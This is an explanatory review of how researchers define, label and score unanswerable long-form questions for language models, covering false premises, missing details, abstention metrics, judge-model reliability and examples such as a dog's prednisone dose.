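# Unanswerable Long-Form Questions and Why Language Models Answer Them

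## What makes a question unanswerable

A question may be unanswerable as it stands because the evidence is missing, the question rests on a mistake, the user left out a necessary detail, or nobody knows the answer. Language models often answer anyway, with a fluent and confident paragraph. Researchers call a plausible statement a hallucination if it is false or the model's evidence doesn't support it. Hallucinations are harmful when someone acts on them, for instance by giving a medicine or filing a visa application, and they are harder to catch in a paragraph than in a single name or date.

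### Questions that need a long answer

Long-form question answering is the task of answering questions that need a paragraph or more of explanation, rather than a name, date or number. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found that earlier definitions stressed depth, open-endedness or paragraph length. Their own definition requires a single, well-defined need for information that calls for several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description. They argue that length alone can't define the task, because one question can have correct answers of different lengths. Even with this definition, their annotators agreed only moderately about which questions qualified in a harder second batch (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). The definition also excludes requests for personal advice and questions with several loosely related parts. People often ask chatbots these kinds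 of questions, and they include some of the most instructive unanswerable cases.

Unlike a short answer, a long one can be right in its first sentence and baseless in its third, and much of it may not answer the question at all. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) analyzed paragraph-length answers from Reddit users, Wikipedia and paid annotators, and found that about half the sentences did something else, such as giving background or an example. A careful writer can use the extra room to say how sure they are and where the information comes from. Some questions that can't be answered in one line can also be answered in a paragraph. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) uses factual questions that have different correct answers depending on how they are interpreted, and the task is to write a summary that would let a reader answer the question under every interpretation.

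### Three senses of "unanswerable"

A question can be unanswerable relative to a given text, relative to what anyone knows, or relative to what a particular model knows.

Many systems give the model a context, which is text that the user or a search engine supplies with the question. A question can be unanswerable from that text but answerable from another source. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) studied two collections of questions from people who wanted to know the answer. Annotators had searched one Wikipedia article per question for a paragraph that answered it, and found none for about half of the questions in one collection and 60% in the other. One of these questions was about the DVD release of the second season of *This Is Us*. The date, 11 September 2018, was available elsewhere. Another asked for the difference between a Bernese mountain dog and a Swiss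 mountain dog, a reasonable long-form question that no single paragraph covered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, left out one of these collections because many of its queries were answerable without any context.

*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) distinguishes a context that lacks the needed information from a model that fails to use information the context contains. Only the first makes a question unanswerable from the text, so a wrong answer alone does not show that the context lacked the information.

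*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formally distinguishes what nobody knows from what one model does not know. It represents a piece of knowledge by the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. If no human has the knowledge, the set is empty. If the set is not empty, but the model's probability of producing the right answer *a* to the question *q* falls below a chosen threshold for every pair, written P(*a* | *q*) < ε, then the model lacks knowledge that some human has. In an intermediate case, the model produces the right answer to one wording of a question but fails on another. Whether a model "does not know" something therefore depends on the threshold and the wordings tried.

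Language models tend to lack the same facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models on rare facts and found that each lacked 67% to 93% of them, depending on the language. The sets of missing facts overlapped heavily across model families, at 0.75 to 0.91 on a measure where 1 means identical sets. Switching to another model would seldom have helped, although people had recorded every one of these facts.

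A model can be right to hold back in one of these senses and wrong in another. If it is given only the Wikipedia article on *This Is Us*, it can correctly say that the article does not contain the DVD date, but not that the date is unknown. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes the opposite conflict. A student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires and whether a grade average is high enough, but the assistant's reference material covers only the degree and the test. Mohammadi counts any added claim against the model even when it is true, because the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source and a figure from the model's memory may be out of date. That rule is sensible for an admissions office, but it would withhold a useful answer from someone idly curious about a DVD.

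Which sense of "unanswerable" applies depends on what the user wants, and a model may need to be told. In Mohammadi's pilot of 30 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence instructing it to answer only from the material and admit the gaps reduced that to zero.

### Six kinds of case

Kirichenko and colleagues sorted existing test questions into six kinds, which give a convenient overview of what makes a question unanswerable. The examples below come from their collection, and some are shortened.

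| Kind of case | Example | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has decided, and more detail from the user would not help |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Orwell did not write it |
| Outdated information | What is the current audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? | The score may have changed since the model's training ended |
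| Subjective matter | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | The answer depends on the standard a person applies |
| Missing detail in the context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | The text does not mention either student's plans |
| Unclear intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | "We" could be any American college team |

The kinds overlap, and Kirichenko and colleagues do not present them as complete. Not all of them fit the three senses neatly. Nobody knows the Olympic host, the model lacks the audience score but a search could supply it, and the text does not give the students' plans. In the Orwell, inventor and tournament examples, the problem is in the question itself rather than in any missing knowledge.

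The right response depends on why a question is unanswerable. A model may give different answers when asked the same question several times. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) proposes that the model ask the user for clarification if the answers vary because the question has more than one plausible reading, and abstain if they vary because the model's facts are inconsistent.

These examples are more obvious than most of the questions that cause trouble. *MultiHoax* (2025) observes that recent models handle blatant false premises easily and that researchers now need subtler ones to test them. Asai and Choi give a subtler example, a real search query asking which Harry Potter film came out in 2008. None did, because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009. Long-form questions can hide such errors even better. Asked to explain why the studio chose 2008 for the sixth film, a model could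 write a paragraph about market conditions and school holidays in which every sentence is plausible and none reveals the mistake.

### The dog and the missing weight

Kirichenko and colleagues introduce the problem with a user whose vet has prescribed prednisone, a steroid, for their dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The user asks how much to give the dog but does not mention her weight. If she weighs *w* kilograms, the dose is 5 × *w* milligrams, so the question has a different correct answer for every *w*.

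Suppose the model replies "50 mg", which is the right dose for a 10 kg dog. A 4 kg dog should get 20 mg, so it would get two and a half times the dose the vet prescribed, while a 30 kg dog would get only a third of its prescribed dose. The owner can't tell that the model made up a weight to get this figure.

Answering only "I don't know" avoids that danger and is true, but it doesn't help the owner. The model could have given the rule, and the owner could probably have found the weight in a minute.

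A third reply gives the rule (multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by five), works it through for a 10 kg dog, and includes a question about this dog's weight. It might add that the prescription, as the user quotes it, does not include how often to give the dose, and that the user can check the label or ask the vet. This is a partial answer that is correct whatever the dog weighs, covers the part of the question that can be answered, and identifies what is missing for the rest.

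The example suggests a general test. A model should judge a question unanswerable as posed when the material it may properly use leaves two or more incompatible answers open and the difference matters to the person asking. That material includes the question, the context and, where the user allows it, the model's own knowledge or a search tool. The judgement applies only to the single definite answer the user wanted, so the model can still give a conditional answer that explains how to work out the dose from the weight without assuming what the weight is.

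The model must also decide whether to ask the user for the missing detail. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* lists four conditions under which asking is ideal, and the question about the dog meets them all: a direct answer would probably be wrong, the user can supply the dog's weight, the model cannot get it any other way, and the model can finish the task once it has the weight. Under OpenAI's rules for its models, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a trivial question, and should usually attempt an answer while saying what information would improve it. That is reasonable for the NCAA question, because a model can name the team it has assumed and the user can correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI agents that write research reports, separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption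 and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing the gap and so leave the user unaware of it.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators judged 100 deliberately vague queries and chose to ask for clarification on at least 96% of them, while Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with no special instruction, asked on about 2%. The annotators had an advantage because they saw each vague query beside its complete version, which included the missing detail. The result is therefore better evidence that the queries had real gaps than that people would have spotted them unaided.

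### Correcting the question

A false premise needs different treatment, because no further detail will produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses a definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel, in which a question presupposes a statement when it can have a true answer only if that statement is true. "When did Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*?" presupposes that Orwell wrote the book. He did not, so any date would be false and the question has no true direct answer.

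A question with a false presupposition still has a true reply, which is to deny the presupposition. Most theorists call this a corrective answer and distinguish it from direct answers, though Duží and Číhalová, in *Questions, Answers and Presuppositions*, hold that the denial is an adequate and complete answer in such cases. Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, points out that someone asked how bananas fly is not undecided about the method but rejects the question, because bananas do not fly. This counts against using "I don't know" as an all-purpose reply. A model that says it doesn't know when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* makes no false claim about the date, but it leaves the user believing that such a date exists.

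### Abstention and over-abstention

A model abstains when it withholds a definite answer because the question cannot have a reliable one. It may say that it does not know, ask for more detail or reject the question's premise. Kirichenko and colleagues count all of these as abstention, along with partial answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same criteria for missing detail and false premises.

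The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a matter of degree. It assigns each response a value from 0 (the model answers) to 1 (it abstains completely), based on three scores, also from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values such as safety. The value is 1 if any score is 0, and 0 if all three scores are 1. For other scores, the designer decides how to combine them, sometimes with a simple confidence threshold.

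A single score for a whole response suits short answers better than long ones. The admissions assistant should answer fully on the degree and the English test and give no answer on the grade average, but a middling *r* would not distinguish that response from a vague reply to all three. Middling scores also cover some bad replies. Wen and colleagues' example of partial abstention is a reply that disclaims any answer and then suggests what the answer might be. Mohammadi would score that reply as a claim, on the principle that a hedge does not cancel one. This is surely right for the dog's owner, because "I can't be certain, but probably 50 mg" still gives the owner a figure.

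Over-abstention is the opposite fault, declining a question that the model could have answered well. Evaluators have to measure it alongside abstention, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore report both recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted. In Mohammadi's pilot, instructing Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to stay within the material cut unsupported claims from 90% of uncovered parts to 6%, but it also raised the share of covered parts on which the model withheld answers from 1% to 7%. Correction can cause a similar problem. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at ordinary questions, where the user has made no mistake.

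## The view that questions can be labelled answerable or unanswerable

The most direct way to measure answerability is to label each question before any model responds. Researchers pair the question with evidence, which may be a paragraph, an article or a large collection of pages, and annotators mark whether the evidence contains an answer. Researchers then score each model by how well its abstentions match these labels.

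There is a strong case for this method. The label is set before the model responds, so a fluent answer cannot influence it. Two annotators can label the same question separately, which lets researchers measure how much the judgement depends on who makes it. Anyone can reuse the labels to test a new model and compare its results with an older model's. Labels also separate answering without support from declining unnecessarily, which a single accuracy figure would combine. A clinic or admissions office choosing an assistant needs to know about both faults. Many of the judgements are also easy. For example, two careful readers would be unlikely to disagree that the question about the dog's prednisone leaves out the dog's weight.

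### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test contains 100 questions, of which 40 are unanswerable. A model abstains on 24 of the unanswerable questions and 6 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 24 of the 40 unanswerable questions, or 60%, and its precision is 24 of its 30 abstentions, or 80%. F1 averages the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 69% here. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so perfect precision cannot make up for very poor recall.

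A model that never abstains has a recall and F1 of zero. One that always abstains has perfect recall, 40% precision and an F1 of 57%, which is uncomfortably close to the 69% for a model that answers nothing.

Precision also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the first model were used in a service where only 5% of questions are unanswerable, and it abstained on answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rates as before. For every 1,000 questions, it would abstain correctly on 30 and needlessly on 95, and its precision would drop from 80% to 24%. A buyer can therefore learn little about ordinary use from a precision figure measured on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

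In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) avoid this by computing a separate rate for each kind of question. Let *C* be the share of unanswerable questions on which the model admits it lacks the answer, and *A* the share of answerable questions it attempts. They treat attempts, rather than abstentions, as the positive class and weight the two kinds of question equally. Precision is then *P* = *A* ÷ (*A* + (1 − *C*)), recall is *A*, and F1 is 2*PA* ÷ (*P* + *A*). For the model above, *A* is 90% and *C* is 60%, so *P* is 69% and F1 is 78%. The other convention gives the same behaviour an F1 of 69%, so F1 figures from different papers are comparable only if both used the same convention.

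### From invented questions to real ones

SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, is the clearest example of this method. As Asai and Choi describe it, annotators read a single paragraph and wrote confusing questions that it did not answer, for instance by changing a name. A third of the training questions were unanswerable. A model that saw only the question could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model Asai and Choi examined reached 94% when it could also see the paragraph. The labels were sound and the evidence was short, and within about two years models had little room left to improve on the test.

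Real questions were harder for models to classify. Asai and Choi studied two collections that pair each question with one Wikipedia article: Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, and TyDi QA, which native speakers of 11 languages wrote. Models could tell answerable from unanswerable questions only 82.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA. People also had trouble with Natural Questions. Any two annotators agreed on 78.9% of the questions, and a single annotator matched the majority on 85.6%, so a model scored against these labels has little room to do better.

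Deciding when to abstain was a major weakness of these systems. When Asai and Choi told one model in advance which questions had answers and what type each answer was, its F1 for finding the right paragraph in Natural Questions rose from 75.8 to 84.6. A single human annotator, without that help, scored 73.4.

To find out what kinds of questions had been labelled "unanswerable", they then examined 800 of them by hand, 450 in English and 350 in five other languages, choosing only those on which the original annotators had been unanimous. They sorted the questions into six categories. At first they agreed on about 70% of the English questions, and after they discussed the common confusions, they agreed on more than 90% of new ones. This is good evidence for the labelling view, since people can learn to agree even about why a question has no answer.

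Of the English questions labelled unanswerable, 38% were too vague or garbled to answer. Another 25% asked for a plain fact that the article lacked, 20% needed an explanation that no single paragraph gave, and 6% needed facts from several places. These last three groups, about half the total, were good questions that were labelled unanswerable because of the limits of one article. Only 3% of the questions rested on a false premise. In the remaining 8%, the annotators had overlooked an answer in the article.

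The model's error rate varied widely across these categories. It wrongly treated 7% of the vague questions as answerable, but 24% of the plain factual ones, where the article often looked relevant. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given an article on the song "My Life", it confidently answered Billy Joel. Its error rate was 49% on the questions with overlooked answers, though in some of those cases it had found the correct answer and was marked wrong.

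### When the answer is a paragraph

A fifth of those English questions had the label because they called for an explanation. Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) show in *MKQA* how much this matters. They had five people search the whole web for an answer to each of 10,000 queries from Natural Questions. The annotators could give a short answer, or mark the query as needing a long answer or as unanswerable. An answer stood if two people gave it, and otherwise one of the test's designers decided. When Natural Questions is scored for short answers, 63% of these queries count as unanswerable. The figure fell to 32.4% when annotators could search the whole web.

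Of that remaining third, 56% did have an answer, but a long one. Longpre and colleagues counted these with the unanswerable questions because a correct paragraph can be worded in too many ways for a program to check it against a list. The models they tested also declined both kinds about equally often. One of the strongest scored 84.2 on questions with long answers and 84.7 on those with none. Training on short answers had taught these models to abstain when a question needed a paragraph. Today's chatbots usually answer such questions, but under this answer key even a model that explained every one perfectly would lose marks on about 18% of the test.

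It is unclear how many of the original labels were mistakes. Longpre and colleagues checked the articles that annotators of Natural Questions had marked as having no answer, and found one of their own answers somewhere in 70.4% of them. They attribute this mostly to annotator error, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% that Asai and Choi found by reading. But the 70.4% comes from matching text, which counts any appearance of the word "Ukrainian" in an article about Ukraine's languages, whether or not the sentence around it answers the question. The 8% is the better guide to how often careful labels fail, though it is probably low for the whole collection because it covers only questions with unanimous labels.

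Questions from a forum for explanations better represent long-form questions. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains 8,466 labelled questions from a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. To avoid the slow work of checking each premise from scratch, annotators read the most upvoted comment and marked whether it identified a false premise in the question. Two people labelled each question, and a third broke ties. In the test set, 25% of the questions had a false premise. For example, one user asked how martial artists punch through cement blocks without breaking a hand, and the top commenter replied that the blocks are not very strong.

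Premises like that one are easy to miss because the question never states them. They also make the label depend on which premises annotators count as false. Yu and colleagues note that another team using the same forum found false premises in only 10% of questions, because that team didn't count premises that a reply only partly rejected.

They scored performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for questions with a false premise and the F1 for questions without one. People who were shown the top comment scored 85.1. People who had to search the web instead scored 70.9, only slightly above the best model without the comment, at 67.1. The models were small classifiers, and later systems are far better, but the human scores are still relevant. Of 44 errors that people made without the comment, 43% came from real disagreement about what the question meant, whether the user had assumed the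 premise or whether it needed correcting. In another 23%, websites contradicted one another.

Labels are therefore fairly reliable when everyone works from the same evidence, but much less reliable when they are meant to describe the question alone. They also leave out most of what the user needs, since the right response to a false premise is to explain the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 3, human raters gave the reference corrections 2.7 and gave corrections from models that worked without the comment 0.6.

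Someone who knows the answer to a question can still label it unanswerable. For *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) took questions that scientists had raised when reviewing papers and asked the papers' authors to label them. For each question, the authors either highlighted the supporting text in the final paper and wrote an answer, or marked the question as unanswerable. They labelled 579 questions about 208 papers and marked 112 as unanswerable. The authors had answered some of these 112 in correspondence with the reviewer but never added the answers to the paper. For those questions, "unanswerable" meant only that a reader could not find the answer in the paper.

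Even an expert's label can mislead when a model sees only the parts of a text that a search tool retrieves. The best search method that Baumgärtner and colleagues tried placed, on average, 69% of the relevant paragraphs among its first ten results. A model that sees only those results will sometimes lack the evidence for an answerable question. It should then abstain, but abstaining would be scored as an error because the question is labelled answerable.

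In *CLAPNQ*, Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues remove that problem by attaching one passage to each question. For the answerable half, they took questions from the Natural Questions dataset that had a paragraph-length answer but no short one. Annotators selected the relevant sentences and combined them into an answer, which averaged 57 words, and a second annotator reviewed answers that drew on scattered sentences. For the unanswerable half, the researchers took questions for which the original annotators had found no answer and attached a random passage from the same Wikipedia article. They matched the opening words of the two halves so that a model could not use "what" or "who" as a clue. They report that models still needed considerable improvement at declining to answer when they should.

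If a question is paired with a random passage, the label "unanswerable" is very likely to be correct, because the passage will rarely contain the answer. The random pairing probably also makes the test easier than real use, where a search tends to return passages that come close to answering the question.

| Collection | Who applied the label | What "unanswerable" means | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
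| SQuAD 2.0, as described by Asai and Choi | The question's writer | The paragraph lacks the answer | 33% |
| Natural Questions, as described by Asai and Choi | Annotators with one Wikipedia article | No single paragraph in it answers the question | 50% |
| MKQA, Longpre and colleagues | Five people searching the web | No short answer | 32% |
| CREPE, Yu and colleagues | Annotators with the top comment | The comment rejects a premise | 25% |
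| PeerQA, Baumgärtner and colleagues | The paper's authors | The paper lacks the answer | 19% |
| CLAPNQ, Rosenthal and colleagues | Annotators of Natural Questions | The attached passage lacks the answer | 48% |

The shares measure different quantities. Three of these collections draw on Natural Questions, but their shares are 50%, 32% and 48% because "unanswerable" means something different in each. This is compatible with the labelling view, provided that researchers state what evidence a label refers to.

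### Responses that decline and answer at once

The more serious objection is that scoring a model requires labelling its responses as well as the questions, and long-form responses can be hard to label. Labelling responses took no effort for the systems of 2020, because each produced either a short phrase or a "no answer" mark. But a paragraph can admit ignorance in its first sentence, make a suggestion in its second and treat the suggestion as fact in its third. If graders cannot tell whether such a paragraph counts as an answer, precision and recall cannot be calculated reliably.

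Thakur and colleagues provide a good test of this view because the labels on their questions are unusually reliable. They gave models a tool that searched only the wiki for the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. They then wrote 700 questions that those pages could answer and 300 about items whose wiki pages were created after that date. A second model checked the old pages for each answer, and the researchers reviewed the 300 by hand. They removed 21 malformed questions and found none that the old pages answered.

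One of the 300 questions is how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The answer is 4, but the old pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item exists. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without search, gave 8 points. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognized item in the game and so would provide 0 points. It also gave the figure for golden armor in case the user meant that.

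Thakur and colleagues give the Qwen reply a label of its own, premise denial, and do not count it as a correct abstention. A model can't infer from old pages that an item does not exist today. Rejecting the premise was the right response to the question about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*, but here the premise is true and the user ends up with a false belief. Many tests would still give the model credit, since they count any rejection of a premise as abstention. Thakur and colleagues scored the 27 models in their study both ways, running 13 of them both with and without reasoning, and the choice made a large difference. These are the average shares of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained correctly:

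| Search available to the model | Only admitted ignorance counts | Premise denials count too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| One search | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 63.9% |

Some of the study's conclusions depend on the scoring rule. Under the strict rule, which counts only admissions of ignorance, Cohere's Command A scored 69.7% on the unanswerable questions with one search, and the Qwen3.5 family scored 35.1%. Under the lenient rule, which also counts denials, they scored 72.0% and 73.9%. Without search, reasoning before answering significantly lowered the scores of 8 of the 13 models under the strict rule and raised none. Under the lenient rule, 3 scores fell and 5 rose. The finding that search helps is safer because it holds under both rules.

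The results then depend on whether graders can recognize a premise denial. A judge model, a smaller version of Gemma 4, labelled every response as an abstention, a premise denial or an answer. Three computer science students independently labelled 70 of the same responses. Thakur and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.57 between pairs of students and 0.74 between the judge and the students. The judge matched the students' majority label on 96% of the responses.

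A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without having any special insight. Suppose each student departs from the consensus on one response in five, each on different ones, and the judge departs on one in 25. Two students will then agree on 60% of the responses, while the judge will agree with each of them on more than three quarters. Because the judge departs from the consensus less often than any single student, it is a reasonable stand-in for a panel, but this doesn't show that the panel's verdict is right.

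Most of the disputes were over responses that give the standard sentence about the context lacking the answer and then deny that the item exists. Nine of the 70 responses did this, and at least two students called seven of them denials. When Thakur and colleagues merged abstentions and denials into one category, agreement rose to 0.67 between students and 0.82 between the judge and students. Graders could therefore tell fairly well whether a response had answered the question, but they had more trouble telling abstentions from denials, and the study's main score depends on that distinction.

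### A judge that did little better than a coin

Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *MARO*. They built a system of the same name that uses 245 Korean policy reports to answer questions, and compared it with a plain search-and-answer system on 100 questions, ten of them unanswerable. Their judge model also gave a yes-or-no verdict on abstention for the unanswerable questions. It matched human reviewers' verdicts in 45 of 80 cases, while a fixed keyword rule matched them in 67.

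Under that rule, a response is a clean refusal if it contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. It is a hedge if it contains the phrase but is longer, or if it contains one of seven other phrases acknowledging missing information. Any other response counts as an answer. In the first of three runs, the plain system cleanly refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 of the 90 answerable ones. MARO gave no clean refusals, but hedged on nine of the ten unanswerable questions and one answerable question. When a user asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, MARO responded that the figure was not in the material, then discussed general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020.

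With a two-way label, the scores for these same responses depend on how hedges are counted. If a hedge counts as abstention, MARO's precision, recall and F1 are all 90%, while the plain system's F1 is 53%. If a hedge counts as an answer, MARO's recall and F1 are both zero and the plain system scores much higher. Khoeurn and colleagues conclude that neither version describes what the reader sees, and that researchers should report hedges separately.

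The strength of the model probably doesn't explain why one judge did so well and the other so badly. Both judges belong to the Gemma 4 family, and Khoeurn and colleagues, whose judge did badly, used the larger one. Their judge failed specifically on abstention. On the correctness of answers, it agreed with reviewers (a kappa of 0.52) more than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.35), as the judge in the *Minecraft* study also did.

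The wording of the task may better explain the difference. Thakur and colleagues gave their judge three labels, a definition of each, and worked examples that included the awkward combinations. In the study by Khoeurn and colleagues, the verdict was one field in a longer grading form, named "abstention_correct". That could mean "did the response correctly abstain?" or "would abstaining be correct here?". One of the six human reviewers read it the second way and had to rate the ten unanswerable questions again. A judge that did the same would answer yes every time and agree with people in roughly half the cases. This is a guess, since Khoeurn and colleagues report only that the field proved unreliable, but it fits the results of AbstentionBench, where a judge that decided only whether a response abstained was 88% accurate.

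The responses also differed. Thakur and colleagues told their models to decline with a set sentence, and most of their questions ask for a single fact, so abstentions were easy to spot. MARO writes full answers with citations, and on an unanswerable question it typically fails by hedging, which a yes-or-no field can't record. Its judge was also given a record of the system's intermediate steps. Khoeurn and colleagues found that this record alone changed the correctness score for only 5 in 100 otherwise identical answers.

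The figure of 45 out of 80 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 80 human verdicts cover only 20 responses, from two systems answering ten questions each, so one misreading by the judge can count as several disagreements. These responses were also an easy test of the keyword rule, because one system always refused and the other never did. No human checked how the rule distinguished a hedge from an answer.

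The two studies suggest that graders can label long responses if the categories match what models do and the instructions cover mixed cases. Three categories may still be too few. In one worked example that Thakur and colleagues gave their judge, a player complains that a furnace keeps running out of fuel and then asks about a creature called the bubble coral golem. The response explains the fuel and admits that it has nothing on the golem. The correct label is abstention, even though the explanation of the fuel is useful. The Korean keyword rule would count a long response like this as a hedge, in the same category as the bus subsidies example. The best reply to the dog's owner, which gives the rule, a worked example and a request for the dog's weight, could be put in that category too.

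## The view that answerability shows in the quality of the answer

Some researchers grade answers on a scale rather than sorting them into categories. They take a good explanation as evidence that the model could answer the question from the text it was given, and a thin or confused one as a sign that something was probably missing. A scale also suits long answers because they can partly succeed. If a passage supports all but one step of an explanation, a grader can give the answer two out of three, whereas an annotator using categories would have to call the question answerable or unanswerable.

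### Grading answers from 0 to 3

Bhat, Meng and colleagues (2023), researchers at Salesforce, introduced the word "answerability" to this kind of grading in *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering*. They wanted to know how far small open models lagged behind ChatGPT on questions that require an explanation drawn from several parts of a text. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still commonly have one model grade another's long answers.

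They took 50 Wikipedia passages in each of nine domains, including physics, medicine, history and sports. The passages ran from 256 to about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). ChatGPT summarized each passage and then wrote three follow-up questions from the summary alone. For comparison, it also wrote three questions directly from each passage, which made 1,350 questions in each set.

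Bhat and colleagues expected the summary questions to be harder, because a summary condenses material from all over a passage. ChatGPT's own assessment supported this only modestly. It classified 31% of the summary questions as requiring more than one pass through the text, compared with 24.4% of the others.

They then asked ChatGPT three times, with slightly different settings, whether each question was unambiguous and answerable from the passage. They dropped the questions rejected by majority vote, which left 1,278 in each set.

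Five models answered the questions, both with and without the passage. They were ChatGPT, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and two sizes of Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 3 on coherence (is it well organized?), relevance (does it keep to the question?), factual consistency (does the passage support it, with nothing made up?) and accuracy (does it answer the question correctly and completely?). These are the averages over all four criteria:

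| Model | Passage questions, with text | Summary questions, with text | Passage questions, without text | Summary questions, without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.93 | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| Alpaca 13B | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.27 | 2.04 |
| Alpaca 7B | 1.96 | 1.89 | 2.04 | 1.64 |
| Llama 13B | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Llama 7B | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

ChatGPT beat the next best model by 22% to 40%. Scores were generally lower on the summary questions than on questions written directly from the passage, though Alpaca 13B did equally well on both when it had the passage. Both Alpaca models did worse on the direct questions with the passage than without it. Bhat and colleagues suggest that these questions were simple enough to answer from memory.

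Passage length also affected the scores. On the summary questions, Alpaca's scores stayed steady up to 1,024 tokens and then fell more steeply than Llama's, while ChatGPT's stayed steady up to the 2,000-token limit. This fall reflects a weakness of the model, because a longer passage does not make a question less answerable.

### What the ratings leave out

Bhat and colleagues removed the questions that ChatGPT's votes marked as unanswerable, so their scores measure how well models answer answerable questions, but not whether models recognize unanswerable ones. A model that never abstained would lose no points. The researchers also tried having Alpaca write the questions, and judged more than 80% of the results to be unanswerable or gibberish. They discarded these too, although they could have used some to test abstention.

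Another weakness of the filter is that ChatGPT generated the questions, classified them as answerable or not, and was then compared with the other models. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated ChatGPT's results. They report no human check of its votes.

Keeping the unanswerable questions would not have been enough, because none of the four criteria rewards abstaining. If a model correctly replied that the passage lacks the answer, GPT-4 might score the reply 3 for coherence and factual consistency, 1 for relevance and 0 for accuracy, an average of 1.75. A fluent invented answer would get 3 on every criterion if GPT-4 missed the fabrication, and perhaps 1.5 on average if GPT-4 caught it. With these scores, abstaining would score higher on average only if GPT-4 caught more than five in six invented answers.

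Real graders treat doubt and refusal inconsistently. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that a small Llama 3 model accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers, but only 47.8% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". For a larger Llama 3 model, acceptance fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges graded by correctness. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), judge models were too lenient. They were supposed to give every refusal the lowest mark, 1, but sometimes gave a 2 or 3, especially if the refusal named what was missing from the context. Still, a reply that names the missing weight is better for the dog's owner than a bare refusal.

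One remedy is to tell the grader what is wrong with the question. *RuozhiBench* (2025), a test made of trick questions, does this and scores answers from 0 to 4. An answer that misses the trick gets 0, and one that acknowledges a flaw without engaging with it gets 1. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests separately from correctness on answerable ones. Both methods require someone to have already identified the unanswerable questions, so they cannot replace labelling.

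### How far to trust a single mark

Bhat and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings by having two people rate 50 answers without knowing which model had written them. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 for factual consistency, 0.66 for coherence and accuracy, and 0.70 for relevance.

If two graders agree on a share *p* of the answers and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). For example, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that a judge model and a person agreed on 86.0% of responses, with a kappa of 0.733. This implies they would have agreed on about 48% by chance, since (0.86 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48) is about 0.73. By the usual convention, Bhat and colleagues' figure for factual consistency is moderate and the others are substantial. With only 50 answers, the difference could be luck,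 but a real difference is plausible because a grader can judge organization from the answer alone, while judging factual consistency requires comparing each statement with the passage.

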